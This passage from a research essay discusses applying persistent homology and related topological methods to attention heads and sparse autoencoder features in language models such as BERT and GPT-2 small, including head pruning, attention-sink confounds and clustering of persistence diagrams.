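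The closest work on heads is by Perez and Reinauer, who scored each head by how strongly its persistence images influenced their classifier, then retrained the classifier on only the highest-scoring heads. On CoLA, its Matthews correlation was 0.539 with all 144 heads, 0.545 with ten, 0.560 with two and 0.492 with one. But they removed heads only from the classifier's input. BERT still ran with all 144, so these results don't show which heads BERT needs.

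They also left out the best heads and kept the rest, and the classifier did about as well as before. Many heads therefore carry much the same information about acceptability. The best heads also differed from task to task, which makes it harder to infer a head's general function from a high score.

*Topology-Aware Layer Pruning for Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) removes whole layers from the model rather than individual heads. It uses zigzag persistence to find layers where few new components or loops appear, and removes those first. Good performance after such pruning would suggest that a layer similar to its neighbours is dispensable, but it wouldn't show that the loops in the remaining layers affect the model's output.

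A test of pruning heads that have no loops would also need to control for sinks. Strong sinks rule out loops, and earlier experiments found that removing a single head with a very strong sink usually makes little difference. Pruning loop-free heads could therefore succeed just because it removes heads with strong sinks, which can be found without computing homology.

### Uses that need no causal claim

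Persistent homology can still help a researcher decide which heads to examine, because they can screen hundreds of heads without choosing a threshold for each. Perez and Reinauer measured the distances between the diagrams of all 144 BERT heads for one sentence at a time and plotted the results on a two-dimensional map. Using the H0 diagrams, they found a cluster of 23 heads for one sentence and 30 for another, with 20 heads in both. Two random groups of those sizes would share about five heads.

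The clusters suggest that a head's diagram reflects something stable about the head. But the clusters didn't match the usual visual classes of attention map, such as diagonal or vertical stripes, and Perez and Reinauer found no common pattern among the H0 diagrams in a cluster. They interpret the clusters as a sign that heads specialise. Other methods are needed to find out what the heads in a cluster have in common.

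Researchers can also compare two models by the distributions of their diagrams. This works even if the models divide a text into different tokens and have different numbers of heads, which would prevent subtracting one model's maps from the other's. The comparison needs the same controls for text length and sinks.

A diagram can suggest where to use more precise tools. If a head's loops form in one kind of sentence but not in another, the tokens on the edges that close those loops are candidates for patching. *Topological Data Analysis and Mechanistic Interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that applying topology directly to a language model's weights or activations gives limited insight. It recommends starting from a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a large set. People can interpret many of these features.

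The post groups such features from GPT-2 small with Mapper, a topological method that divides data into overlapping clusters and links the clusters that share members. One region of the graph contains features for phrases that express relationships, such as "associated with" and "according to". A follow-up comment describes a large group of features that respond to the previous token, most of which had wrong automatic explanations. Mapper doesn't compute persistence, but each of its points is a feature with a proposed meaning. A researcher can check that meaning against text and then switch off the feature in the model.
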